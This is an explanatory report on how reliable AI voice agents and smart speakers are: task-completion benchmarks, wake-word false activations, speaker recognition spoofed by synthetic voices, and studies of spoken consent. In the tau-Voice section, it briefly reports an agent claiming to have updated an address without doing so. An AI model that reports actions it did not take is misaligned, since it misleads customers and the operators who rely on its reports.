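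An agent can leave a customer with a false impression without making anything up. Suppose Rory sets up a payment plan with twelve instalments when the customer agreed to six, and then truthfully says, "I've set up your payment plan." The customer hangs up believing she has the plan she agreed to. To show her the error, a receipt has to give the number of instalments recorded in the billing system, not just confirm that a plan exists.

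Call centres often care about "containment", which Meyer and colleagues define as the share of calls that the automated system resolves without handing them to a human. A manager who treats every call that ends without a transfer as resolved would count most of these failures as successes, and so would a manager who relies on a satisfaction survey at the end of the call.

### Several requests in one call

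People often call about more than one thing, and small error rates add up. *VAmoS Part Deux* tried candidate tasks on one reference agent before its main run, and the agent completed 94 of 112 single requests (83.9%). If every request in a longer call succeeded at that rate, regardless of how the others went, the chance of completing all n requests would be 0.839ⁿ.

| Requests in the call | Completed | Observed rate | Rate predicted by multiplication |
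|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 of 112 | 84% | (starting point) |
| 2 | 29 of 39 | 74% | 70% |
| 3 | 32 of 51 | 63% | 59% |
| 4 | 27 of 106 | 25% | 50% |

If an agent handles a single request correctly five times out of six, multiplying that rate across four requests gives it only about an even chance of handling them all correctly. For two and three requests, the predictions were close to the observed results, and the small differences are well within what chance would produce. For four requests, the agent succeeded half as often as predicted.

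Agents sometimes lose track of requests in long calls. In the main run, agents missed an action that the caller had already confirmed because she had moved on to her next request. But the four groups contain different tasks, so the four-request calls may simply have included harder requests. They would not need to be much harder. If the agent's success rate on each of those requests was 71% instead of 84%, multiplying the four rates would predict 25% success, even if the agent never lost track. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same requests alone and in combination.

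Errors can also be linked so that an agent completes more long calls than multiplying its success rates on individual requests would suggest. For example, an agent that fails 16% of calls at the identity check and handles everything after it perfectly would complete 84% of calls, whether they contained one request or four.

In the main run, completion across all fourteen systems was 56.3% for tasks with two requests, 34.9% for those with three and 23.8% for those with four. The same caution applies here, because the tasks also differed between these groups.

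### What speech costs compared with typing

τ-Voice, which dates from March 2026, has 278 tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Typed agents can attempt the same tasks, so the test gives an idea of what is lost when customers speak. GPT-5, working in text and with time to reason, completed 85%. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31%, 49% and 51% in clean audio. When the researchers added accents, noise, poor phone lines and interruptions, the figures fell to 26%, 35% and 38%.

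On these figures, the voice agents kept only 30% to 45% of GPT-5's performance under realistic conditions. This comparison puts them at a disadvantage, because a reasoning model can work through a problem before it replies, whereas a caller expects an answer within a second or so. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason before replying, completed 54% of tasks, just three percentage points more than the best voice agent in clean audio. The gap with GPT-5 matters to a customer choosing between a company's chat window and its phone line, provided that the chat window runs on a similar model. The gap with GPT-4.1 is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how much the audio reduces performance, but the drop from clean to realistic audio is a better measure because it compares the same voice agent under both conditions.

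In the main results, the three voice agents completed between 45% and 71% of retail tasks in clean audio and between 30% and 45% in realistic audio. The researchers ran the retail tasks a second time, and the pooled results range from 42% to 68% in clean audio and from 29% to 43% in realistic audio. The pooled figures are the better estimate because they rest on more calls, but the conclusion is the same.

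In the retail tasks, the researchers also added one difficulty at a time. Accents lowered the agents' scores by ten percentage points on average, callers' interruptions and other conversational habits by seven, and noise by four. The effect of accents varied widely between suppliers, lowering xAI's score by 18 points and Google's by one. All the accents came from synthetic voices, so these figures are only indicative, but if they hold for real callers, a caller's chance of getting her order changed depends on her accent and the shop's choice of supplier.

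Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and attributed most of the failures to the agent rather than the simulated caller. Identity checks were the main obstacle. The agents got names and e-mail addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, the remedy τ-Voice prescribes for unclear audio. These errors prevented the rest of the call from succeeding.

VAmoS Energy shows the same weakness indirectly. Its identity check accepts names that sound alike, and *VAmoS Part Deux* reports that 336 passing calls, roughly three in ten of all passes before exclusions, depended on this leniency. A stricter check would have rejected those customers, while a looser one makes impersonation easier.

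The reviewers also heard an agent claim to have updated a shipping address when it had sent no command. A database check catches this error because the old address is still there. It would not catch an agent that stores the right address and then reads out a wrong one. Meyer and colleagues point out that τ-Voice scores only the final state of the database.

### Newer scores, and customers who change their minds

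The March scores are already out of date. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a completion rate of 84.7% for GPT-Live-1 on English tasks. The figure comes from Sierra, which sells customer-service agents and whose researchers built τ-Voice. If the tasks are comparable to those in the March test, the best voice agent has, within months, matched the score a typed agent achieved in March.

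The same system, GPT-Live 1, completed 39.2% of the calls in VAmoS Energy. The two setups may have differed in important ways, but the gap is a good reason not to quote either number as the success rate of voice agents, since an agent can do very well on one set of tasks and fail most of another.

He and colleagues at Tencent tested five commercial voice agents for a weakness that an overall score tends to hide. Each agent was given 140 cases set in everyday situations such as travel, cooking and shopping. In many of these, the caller makes five requests at once, one of which takes a minute to process and the others five to fifteen seconds. While the work is under way, the caller asks for one result first, withdraws a request or adds a new one. The best agent obtained and announced all the required results in only 55% of such cases.

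Interruptions caused a related problem. The caller would break in while the agent was reading out its results, to ask a question or request a pause, and then let it continue. To resume correctly, the agent has to remember how much the caller has already heard. Four of the five agents left out, on average, at least 23% of the items they should have reported. The system may have done everything a customer asked, but she never hears about part of it and may ring back to ask for it again.

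### Right once, or right every time

Pass@1 measures how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt, which is what matters to a customer who calls once. A company that takes thousands of similar calls also wants to know whether its agent succeeds at the same task every time. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems on 213 scenarios from airline service, healthcare staff support and IT support, with five attempts at each.

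The researchers' accuracy score has three parts. The final database must match the correct one exactly. The agent must stay faithful to the policy and to what its tools returned, so it must not misstate a fee, for example. It must also pronounce important details correctly, which the researchers check in the audio. Other tests tend to neglect pronunciation, even though a caller who hears one wrong letter in a confirmation code cannot notice the error.

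The researchers then report accuracy in three ways: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts passes. Pass^k is stricter and estimates the chance that all k attempts pass. To calculate it, the researchers raise each scenario's pass rate to the power k and average the results over all scenarios. For example, an agent that passes a scenario four times out of five has about a 33% chance of passing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

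| System | Database correct | All accuracy conditions met (pass@1) | At least one of five attempts (pass@k) | All five attempts (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 + Sonic 3 | 60.9% | 50.4% | 80.9% | 21.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 73.9% | 46.7% | 71.0% | 28.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 47.3% | 29.2% | 55.2% | 13.2% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the database in the right state in 73.9% of attempts but met all three conditions in only 46.7%. More than a quarter of its attempts would therefore have passed a test that checked only the database, even though they failed at least one of the other conditions.

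The last two columns matter for anyone deciding which calls to automate. Bogavelli and colleagues found a median gap of 44 percentage points between pass@k and pass^k across the twelve systems, which means that agents complete many tasks on some attempts and fail them on others. A company therefore can't rely on sending a few difficult kinds of request to its staff and letting the agent handle the rest. A successful demonstration is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle the next hundred calls.

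They also tested a French accent. With it, the task completion rate of systems that first turn speech into text fell by ten percentage points on average, and by 17 for the worst-affected system. Systems that process the sound directly showed no significant loss of accuracy. The researchers used only one French-accented voice, so part of the difference may come from that voice rather than the accent.

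### Finding the step that failed

When an agent fails a whole call, the score does not show whether it misheard the customer or understood her and then made a mistake. *Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by keeping the agent fixed, feeding it text from different speech recognisers and comparing the results. The tasks involve operating a computer rather than serving customers, but people recorded the 31.82 hours of instructions, whereas most of the other tests use synthetic voices.

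Engineers usually judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra words compared with the number of words spoken. Chiba and colleagues found that a version of this measure predicted success poorly. Its correlation with task results was 0.22, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This is what one would expect if a single wrong filename can ruin a task while a dozen wrong articles do no harm. Their own measure breaks each task into its smallest requirements, checks which of them survive in the transcript, and applies the task's original scoring rules to the survivors. It reached 0.47, which is better but still accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in results. (For this comparison, they ran the agent on synthetic versions of the recordings, because running it on every human one would have cost ten times as much.)

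One of their results suggests that better transcription alone may not fix voice agents. When a language model repaired one recogniser's transcripts using clues from the files the agent could see, the share of task value that survived in the transcript rose from 33% to 55%, but the agent's success rate stayed at just under 23%. The repair did help on the fifteen tasks with the most clues, where success rose from 41% to 52%.

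*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap, which is how to tell whether noise caused an agent's failure. An agent that fails in a noisy room might also have failed in a quiet one, so a tester has to run the same agent on the same task twice, once with the original recording and once with an altered copy. VAmoS Energy only partly provides this comparison. It rotates four backgrounds across the three attempts at each task, so no task can run in all four.

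The proposed procedure, TRACE, also judges whether the agent reached the goal separately from whether it got there properly. In one example, a customer asks the agent to send a package to fifteen Oak Street, and the tester replaces the word "fifteen" with silence. The agent should ask for the number. If it guesses correctly, it has reached the goal but still fails, because the next guess could send a package to a stranger. An agent that sends the package to number fifty, cancels after the customer objects and then orders again also fails, even though the customer ends up with the order she wanted. Testers also count the extra turns the customer needs, since a safe agent can still be tiresome to use.

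Ivry and colleagues have proposed TRACE but have not yet tested it on real agents. The success rates in their paper are made-up numbers that show how to do the calculation.

### How far to trust the numbers

The simulated callers are the most obvious weakness of these tests. Of the 402 calls that *VAmoS Part Deux* excludes, 305 involved a caller that skipped a request, gave away a figure it was supposed to ask for, or hung up. Vapi was affected most, because its agent filled the silence with stock phrases while a tool was running, and the caller tended to hang up despite instructions to wait. Removing those calls raised Vapi's completion from 14.7% to 20.5%. Bogavelli and colleagues check for such behaviour before they score a call, and had to rerun 12% of attempts on the four systems they examined.

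The simulated callers in τ-Voice have perfect memories and more patience than most people, which should make the agent's job easier. But a person who suspects a mistake might ask for the balance again or demand a reference number, and so catch errors that a simulated caller lets through. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The graders make mistakes too. In a trial for VAmoS Energy, a language model and a conventional program agreed on 99.1% of 744 checks, but both can be wrong. When the researchers reviewed 116 suspect verdicts, they found 43 good calls that the grader had failed and one bad call that it had passed. They removed the confirmed errors. Any remaining errors probably make the agents look slightly worse than they are, although a separate audit of 72 calls found no wrong verdicts.

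The low scores in VAmoS Energy are also partly deliberate, because the researchers estimated how hard each combination of requests would be and picked difficult ones. The 29.1% score is therefore not evidence that seven in ten real calls to a utility go wrong. Every system failed the same three tasks, in which a customer has paid her bill but missed an instalment on her payment plan. The account tool shows no arrears on the bill, and agents report this without checking the plan. Real company databases contain many similar traps.

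The suppliers had no chance to optimise their products for these tests. VAmoS Energy includes one configuration of each system, which the researchers connected themselves. Bogavelli and colleagues deliberately kept the default settings for deciding when a caller has finished speaking, and expect that tuning them would raise the scores.

Several of these tests come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Veris AI operates a platform for testing agents, so alarming results are good advertising for it. Sierra, Salesforce and ServiceNow, which employs the EVA-Bench researchers, all sell agents to businesses. This doesn't show that anyone distorted the results, and both Veris AI and ServiceNow have published code that outsiders can inspect. But a utility can check its own phone line more directly by taking a random sample of recorded calls and comparing what each customer asked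 for with the entry that the call left in the customer's account.

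## Measurements of who or what gave the command

The simulated callers in those tests were usually the customers they claimed to be, and each had a reason to call. In a real home, a command may come from a visitor, a child, a television or a machine that imitates the owner. An institution therefore has to establish that someone addressed the system and that this person was entitled to give the command. Engineers use wake word detectors for the first task and speaker recognition for the second. Both methods compare a score with a threshold, and both produce false acceptances and false rejections.

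### How a wake word detector decides

Sending every sound in a home to a company's servers would be slow and intrusive, so a small program on the device listens for one phrase, the wake word. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, took apart the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. The program gave each sound a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matched the wake word. Above 0.57, the Echo turned on its light and began to send audio to Amazon. Between 0.1 and 0.57, it logged a near miss and sent nothing.

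A more powerful program in Amazon's cloud then checked for the wake word again. If it did not detect the word, the Echo stopped sending audio within a second or two and gave no answer. Amazon also stored acoustic fingerprints of advertisements that contain the wake word, so that its own commercials would not set off customers' devices.

With a higher threshold, the device responds less often to sound from the television but also misses more of its owner's requests. The Echo lowered its threshold to 0.43 while it was playing music or in a call, presumably because a voice is harder to pick out over other sound. The lower threshold makes it easier to interrupt a song, but also to trigger the device by accident.

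Even a very accurate detector will sometimes make mistakes, because it makes so many judgements. Suppose it judges one stretch of sound per second and wrongly accepts one in 10,000. It makes 3,600 judgements an hour, so a household that talks all evening can expect a false activation about every three hours.

Horvitz's formula would set a higher threshold where an unwanted action does more harm. A wake word detector cannot adjust its threshold this way, because it has to decide before anyone has made a request. The same threshold therefore applies whether the user goes on to ask for a song or a £400 ticket, and any extra caution about the ticket has to come later.

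### What happened when researchers played television to speakers

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers played 134 hours of television drama and comedy, with more than a million words of dialogue, to seven smart speakers running Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri and Cortana. A camera recorded when each device lit up, and the researchers searched the subtitles to see whether anyone had said the wake word. They ran the whole experiment twice in the United States and twice in Britain.

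The researchers' headline figure of 0.95 false activations an hour is a maximum, from one Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" during the series *Riverdale*. Over all twelve shows in the American runs, the Cortana speaker had the most false activations, with 54 different ones. The researchers counted an activation once even if it happened in both runs, so the speaker's rate was between one every two and a half hours and one every five. Echo Dots that listened for "Alexa" had fewer false activations.

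Some triggers sounded a little like the wake word, such as "head coach" and "pickle" for "Echo" and "hey, Charity" for "Hey Siri". Dubois and colleagues found no resemblance in many others. Most false activations were also hard to reproduce, since the same scene triggered the same device in fewer than a quarter of the replays. A customer who says the television placed an order therefore can't count on proving it by replaying the episode.

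Most activations lasted a few seconds, but on Apple's HomePod one in ten lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to speak a short order. The experiment did not measure how often the overheard dialogue led to a command, because it was about privacy. Its rates are also for devices from 2019 and 2020, kept in a cabinet with a television that played dialogue constantly.

*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), which covers a month of Alexa use in older people's homes, is more informative about ordinary use. Alexa responded when nobody had meant to address it in 15 of 2,552 exchanges, and failed to hear a request in 69. Repeating the request straight away worked in only 36% of the unheard cases. In another 49 exchanges, the person had used the wrong wake word. Accidental responses were much rarer than unheard requests, but one accidental purchase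 can do more harm than many unheard questions about the weather.

### A second check on the words

Once a false activation has been transcribed, it may look like any other request. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes an attempt at Samsung to catch such cases before the assistant answers. The system uses the sound, the words and the state of the device to estimate whether the user meant to speak to the assistant. If somebody says "stop" or "I didn't ask you", it also stores a description of the conditions and compares later activations with it.

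The researchers tested the system on 3,667 activations of a commercial assistant, 1,309 of which people had labelled as unintended. They assembled this set for testing, so its share of unintended activations may not match the share in everyday use. The system blocks an activation only if its confidence that nobody addressed the device reaches a threshold. In the table, "difficult" requests are genuine requests with problems such as noise, mispronunciation or a cut-off recording.

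| Version | Threshold | Unintended activations let through | Clear requests blocked | Difficult requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without learning | 0.85 | 44.7% | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| Without learning | 0.90 | 74.6% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| With learning | 0.85 | 56.8% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| With learning | 0.90 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 6.5% |

Without learning, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 halves the number of genuine requests the system blocks, but increases the share of unintended activations it lets through from under half to three quarters. Learning reduces both errors at 0.90. With learning at 0.85, the system blocks fewer genuine requests but lets through more unintended activations.

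The evidence for learning is weaker than it looks. The system had learned from some of the difficult requests it was tested on. The cleaner test uses 180 activations from other sessions, all of which the version without learning had misjudged. Saraswat and colleagues report that learning removed 54% of those errors, but with only two possible answers, a coin toss would have corrected about half of them. Even the better versions let through more than half of the unintended activations, so they are a poor safeguard for anything that costs money.

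The user's reaction also comes too late to prevent the first mistake. If sound from a television triggers an order in an empty room, nobody is there to stop it.

### Recordings, and a $68 million settlement

A voice assistant that is activated by mistake can go on to carry out an action. *A First Look at Privacy Risks of Android Task-executable Voice Assistant Applications* (Pan, Ge and Sun, 2025) describes a family in Portland, Oregon, whose Echo recorded a private conversation and sent it to somebody in their address book, although nobody in the family had asked it to. Amazon explained that the device had mistaken background talk for a series of commands.

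Most of the legal disputes have been about the recording itself. National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT’LL BE 68 MILLION!* reported that a federal court in California approved a $68 million settlement over Google Assistant on 13 October 2026. The plaintiffs claimed that Google's devices had recorded private conversations after false activations, known in the case as "False Accepts", and that Google had passed some recordings to outside contractors. The case did not concern mistaken purchases, and its "Purchaser" class consists of people who bought Google's devices.

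By the end of September, people had filed about 1.49 million claims. Each person who claims for a recording can expect roughly $2 to $10. According to the notice to claimants, *Class Action Settlement For Individuals Who Purchased a Google-Made Assistant Device* (Scott+Scott and Lowey Dannenberg, 2026), Google denies the allegations and the court has not ruled on them. The settlement gives companies a financial reason to reduce false activations, but it doesn't show how often false activations lead to an unwanted order.

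### How software recognises a speaker

To enrol in speaker recognition, a customer says a few phrases, which the software turns into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that reflects features such as pitch, timbre and rhythm. When somebody speaks later, the software makes a new set of numbers and scores its similarity to the voiceprint. If the score is above a threshold, the software accepts the speaker as the customer.

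A false acceptance lets the wrong person in, and a false rejection turns the right person away. For a given system, a stricter threshold reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. The consequences depend on how many callers are impostors. Suppose a bank that accepts voices as identification receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them from impostors, and its software has a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 5%. These are invented figures, but the pattern is general:

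- Of the 100 impostors, the software accepts one and rejects 99.
- Of the 99,900 real customers, it rejects 4,995.

About 98% of the rejected callers are therefore real customers. A failed voice check is poor evidence of fraud, and the bank needs a second way to identify these customers. If it does this by asking for a date of birth, impostors will get through that way.

The false acceptance rate also depends on which impostors the bank tested. A bank that tested only strangers speaking in their own voices might measure a rate of 1%. If synthetic imitations of the customer's voice pass three times in four, the same software would accept about 75 of every 100 impostors who used them.

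### What three home assistants did for the wrong voice

*Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants*, published by Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues in June 2026, tested a HomePod, an Amazon Echo Show and a Google Home Mini in a quiet living room. The researchers made harmless requests, such as for music, and sensitive ones, such as for the owner's address, a purchase or a phone call. They did this before anyone had enrolled a voice, then with the enrolled owner, other people, recordings and synthetic speech.

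| Voice | HomePod | Alexa | Google Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before enrolment | Harmless requests only | Completed an Amazon purchase and gave the home address | Gave personal details of the owner and the owner's contacts |
| Generic synthetic voice, after enrolment | Ignored everything | Rejected sensitive requests | Rejected sensitive requests |
| Imitations of the owner from four systems | Accepted one | Accepted all four | Accepted three |

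The purchase on Alexa went through without any check, and the owner's phone received no message. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues point out that a thief would gain little, because the goods would go to the registered address and the owner could return them. But the owner would first have to notice the purchase. A later summary in the paper contradicts this account, describing devices without an enrolled voice as limited to harmless requests. The detailed account is more likely to be right, since it names the purchase and discusses it at length, but somebody should repeat the test.

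After enrolment, all three devices checked the speaker's voice only in the activation phrase. If the owner said "Alexa" and a visitor finished the sentence, the device treated the whole request as the owner's. Alexa also offered to learn the voice of a speaker it did not recognise, and then accepted that person's commands. It told unknown speakers that it was unsure who was talking, but named the account owner. In a shared household, the device is linked to one person's account, but anyone in the room can use it.

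Schönherr and colleagues explain that manufacturers deliberately do not use voice profiles to control whether a smart speaker responds, because they want guests to be able to use it. The profiles give each member of the household the right playlist or calendar, and manufacturers do not offer them as a security feature. That is reasonable for playlists but becomes a problem when a company adds purchases to the same device and relies on the same profiles.

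The results for imitations show that such attacks can work, but do not establish how often they would, because the researchers enrolled one owner, used a few imitations and stood within a metre of the device. People are no better at detecting fake voices by ear. In an online game that the researchers built, visitors trying to tell human voices from synthetic ones were right in 57% of 890 answers, when guessing would have given about 50%.

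HomePod's best protection was the owner's iPhone rather than voice recognition. The phone had to be nearby for HomePod to send a text message, and if HomePod did not recognise the speaker, the owner could confirm her identity on the phone with her face or a passcode. Without the phone nearby, even an intruder who imitated her voice perfectly could not have sent the message. Like the PIN for spoken payments in India, the phone provides a check that a bystander cannot overhear or imitate.

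### Who gets turned away

A false rejection can lock a person out of her own account, and an average error rate can hide how often this happens to some customers. At the bank with a false rejection rate of 5%, the rate could be 4% for 95% of customers and 24% for the rest, who would fail the check about once in every four calls. A second attempt may not help them, because whatever made the software reject their voices the first time is still there.

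The tests of voice agents in the previous section found large accent effects for some suppliers, though they used synthetic voices or very few voices. The Samsung results suggest a similar problem one step earlier. At a threshold of 0.85, the version without learning blocked 21% of difficult requests, compared with 6% of clear ones. The difficult requests include 476 with pronunciation problems and many with traffic or background talk, so the gap does not measure discrimination by accent.

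Unclear speech can also activate a smart speaker by mistake. In the television experiment, *Narcos* caused the most false activations per word, and Spanish dialogue set off many of them. Dubois and colleagues also found triggers in heavily accented, quiet and sung lines. A household that speaks Spanish at home and accented English to its smart speaker may therefore get more unwanted activations and fewer intended ones, though this experiment did not test real households.

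People with speech impairments have the most to gain from a phone line that can interpret their speech, but they may also be the first it rejects. Someone whose speech varies with fatigue or illness may not match her own enrolment recording, and someone who pauses in the middle of a word may never get through the activation phrase. Even a sore throat can cause a rejection, which is why Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues regard the iPhone check as useful for a hoarse owner. A stricter voice threshold would keep out more impostors, but also more of these customers. A company that wants to identify callers by voice should publish its rejection rates for such groups and offer an alternative that doesn't require a smartphone.

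### The right person and the wrong act

Even when the software has recognised the right person, not everything that follows is necessarily her decision. Permissions on a phone can be misread in the same way. On Android, an app needs the owner's permission before it can read her contacts or place a call. Pan and colleagues examined ten voice assistants and found one that had no permission to make calls but could still make them, because it passed the spoken command to a companion app that did. The companion app checked its own permission and dialled.

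They describe this as gaining privileges without the user's consent, which is a little strong. The owner must have installed the companion app and allowed it to use the phone, and the two apps appear to come from the same developer. She may not have understood that this let anyone who could speak to the assistant place a call through it. She had permitted one program to perform a kind of act, without specifying who could ask for it or on what occasion.

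A recognised voice has the same limitation. Even if a voice check identifies the owner with complete certainty, its score is the same whether or not she is giving an order. She may be reading a recipe aloud, joking, quoting an advertisement or talking to her husband. She may have said the activation phrase herself before her son shouted the name of a toy. Or, like the woman with the electricity bill, she may only be promising to pay later.

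## Studies of people who consent and delegate by voice

A customer can agree to something she hasn't taken in, even when the system has identified her and heard every word correctly. Four studies of people and voice systems give some idea of what makes people accept a spoken request, what they do when an assistant gets something wrong, and whom they blame. None of them measures how often a question catches a mistake, so they can't replace the invented figure used in the earlier calculation of when an agent should ask.

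### Hearing a request instead of reading it

In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) registered their hypotheses and planned analyses, then ran two experiments in which imaginary voice apps asked participants for permission to use their personal data. The participants lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

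In one experiment, 343 people each read a request on screen or heard it in a synthetic British voice, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to accept it. The requests had three levels of intrusiveness. The mild version of a ride-hailing app's request asked for a pick-up address and first name, which the app would use for that ride, share with nobody and then delete. The medium version asked for a phone number instead of the name, and the app would also use the data for special offers, share it with other European companies and keep it for six months. The most intrusive version asked for credit card information, which the company could use for anything it deemed helpful, share worldwide and keep for ten years.

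People were less willing to accept the medium request when they heard it than when they read it. The test statistic implies a modest effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, a randomly chosen reader gave a higher score than a randomly chosen listener about 64 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The figure is about 61 for the mild request and 55 for the most intrusive. Once the researchers allow for having run three tests, neither of those differences is statistically reliable, and the medium one only just is (p = 0.042, against the usual limit of 0.05). Leschanowsky and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to accept spoken requests, which is broader than their results justify.

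It isn't clear why listeners held back. They did not reliably rate the requests as more intrusive or harder to understand than readers did. Some who heard the stronger versions wanted the terms in writing or a link to more information, and one said the AI voice did not inspire confidence. Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that spoken requests are still a novelty and may give people less of a sense of control. If novelty is the reason, the extra caution will probably fade as people get used to spoken requests.

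People could fail to understand the request whether they heard it or read it. One listener who had just heard that the app would delete the data after the interaction asked how long it would keep the data, and so did a person who had read the same statement. Both could replay or reread the request as often as they liked. Real systems may allow less time. Amazon's voice-consent feature times out after eight seconds and sends the user to the phone app.

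### The speed of "accept" and "decline"

The other experiment tested whether a company could influence people's answers by changing how its system pronounces the options. A fitness app's request ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept", and the researchers sped up one of the options by 20% or left both at normal speed. When one word was sped up, they expected the other to stand out and more people to choose it. They had used small listening tests to help choose a change that sounded natural but that people could usually detect when comparing recordings side by side.

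The final sample was 594 people, who each heard one version and clicked a button. The researchers excluded another 35 who failed an attention check or moved on before the recording, which lasted nearly 18 seconds, could have finished. The table shows the share who accepted.

| Request | Both words at normal speed | "Decline" faster | "Accept" faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 87.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% |
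| Medium | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% |
| Most intrusive | 25.0% | 31.8% | 23.3% |

The prediction failed. For the mild and medium requests, people accepted most often when "Accept" was the hurried word, and the differences between the three versions were not statistically significant for any request. The researchers then compared everyone who had heard a hurried word, whichever word it was, with everyone else. The odds of accepting were about 1.5 times as high among those who had heard one (p = 0.047), which would raise a 40% chance of accepting to about 50%.

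That would be a large effect for such a small change in a recording, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers combined the groups only after finding that both leaned towards accepting, which their theory had not predicted. They suggest that people reflect more when the two options are spoken evenly, and fall back on habit when they are not. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, and they advise caution themselves. Somebody should repeat the experiment with the combined comparison as the main hypothesis.

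If the effect is real, customers are unlikely to report it. Those who heard a hurried word did not think the speed of the words mattered more to their decision than the others did, and they did not regret their choices more.

The content of the request affected acceptance far more than how the app pronounced the options. At normal speed, acceptance fell from 87% to 25% as the request became more intrusive, so most people evidently took in at least part of it. Still, a quarter agreed to share their medical history worldwide and let the company keep it for ten years. The participants were rather concerned about privacy, scoring an average of 47.6 out of 56 on a standard questionnaire. Their choices were hypothetical, though, and some might have hesitated if the app had been real.

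People who enjoyed trying out new technology were also more likely to accept, and the odds rose by about half with each extra point on a six-point scale. Leschanowsky and colleagues suspect that experienced users have learned to accept permissions automatically, which would fit the earlier worry about customers who say "yes" from habit.

Neither experiment closely resembles a phone call to a company. Participants did not have to answer aloud, nobody was waiting for their reply, and the requests contained no mistakes for them to catch. Only the comparison of readers and listeners tests whether speech itself makes a difference, because the experiment on word speed compares one way of speaking with another.

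### Warnings about who is asking

A customer who gives permission should know who is receiving it. This is hard to tell with Alexa, because outside companies supply many of its functions, which Amazon calls skills. A skill needs the customer's explicit permission to get data from her Amazon account, but it can ask for her phone number during a conversation without any permission step.

Sabir and colleagues interviewed 21 Alexa users in the United States for *Privacy by Voice* (2026). About half did not realise that their information could go to outside companies. One woman did not know that the "brown noise" she played came from a separate skill until the researchers had her look in her Alexa app. The app had listed her skills all along, but she had evidently had no reason to check.

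Most interviewees were happy to give out harmless details aloud but preferred the formal permission system for sensitive ones. One pointed out that anyone in the room can answer a spoken question, and another worried that the device might hear "no" as "yes". Most wanted a warning before they handed over personal information, and some wanted the warning to name the recipient.

The researchers then made videos of a to-do list skill that asks for personal information. In half of them it asks for a phone number so that it can text reminders, and in the rest it asks for a home address, which a to-do list doesn't need, to "complete the profile". Alexa warns the user that her information will go to the skill's developers, but when and how it does so differs between videos. Each of the 160 participants, all owners of home assistants in the United States, watched five of the twenty versions and rated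 from 1 to 5 whether Alexa should adopt the warning. The table shows average ratings for the versions with a spoken warning and no phone notification.

| Spoken warning | Phone number | Home address |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request, usual voice, waits for permission | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Before the request, usual voice, carries on | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| After the user has answered, usual voice | 3.18 | 2.93 |
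| Before the request, different voice, waits for permission | 3.33 | 3.30 |
| Before the request, different voice, carries on | 2.62 | 3.25 |
| After the user has answered, different voice | 2.51 | 2.60 |

People clearly preferred a warning before the request, in Alexa's usual voice. Adding a phone notification made no reliable difference. It is less clear whether they wanted Alexa to wait for permission after the warning, partly because it cannot do so when the warning comes after the user has answered. The study therefore could not fully separate the effect of the warning's timing from that of waiting for permission. People rated the versions that waited and used the usual voice as the least inconvenient, even though these required an extra answer.

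The user can still refuse to give a phone number when the skill asks for it, even if there is no pause for a reply after the warning. A payment may go through without another question, so that kind of warning would not be enough.

The preference for the usual voice seems to contradict the interviews, in which several people suggested using a different voice. One of them, however, wanted outside companies' skills to have their own voice, so that users would notice when somebody other than Amazon was speaking. The videos didn't test this idea, because Alexa and the skill sounded the same and only the warning changed voice. The ratings are therefore evidence only against giving warnings in a different voice.

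The ratings measure how much people liked a warning, not whether it worked. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to give a real phone number. People may like a warning in the usual voice because it blends in, but blending in is how users came to confuse skills with Alexa. Sabir and colleagues could have tested the warnings better by asking viewers afterwards who would receive the number.

Participants also disagreed about how often they wanted to hear the warning. Of the 160 participants, 63 wanted it only the first time they used a skill, 60 every time the skill asked for personal information, and 31 occasionally. One interviewee expected people to ignore frequent warnings, as they click "next" through the terms when they install software. The videos were too short to test whether people would ignore them.

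### When the assistant gets it wrong at home

Ratings of videos are a poor guide to what people do at home. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, the source of the earlier figures on false activations, followed 19 people aged 66 to 94 in 15 homes for four weeks. A recorder attached to each Echo Dot captured every exchange and the ten seconds after it, so the researchers could hear people's reactions, which Amazon's logs often leave out or mislabel.

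About one in four exchanges with Alexa (632 of 2,552) went wrong. In the largest group of errors (204), Alexa heard the words correctly but misunderstood what the person wanted. The exchanges took place in 2024 or earlier, before Amazon rebuilt Alexa on generative AI, so the error rate is out of date. How people dealt with errors may well have changed less.

Participants noticed most of the errors that disrupted a conversation, and in 80% of these cases they either reacted aloud or tried to correct the error. But they reacted aloud to only 14% of all errors, not counting attempts at correction. They said some form of "no" 27 times, interrupted 21 times, laughed 14 times and thanked the device six times. A company that judged its assistant by spoken complaints would miss nearly all of the assistant's errors.

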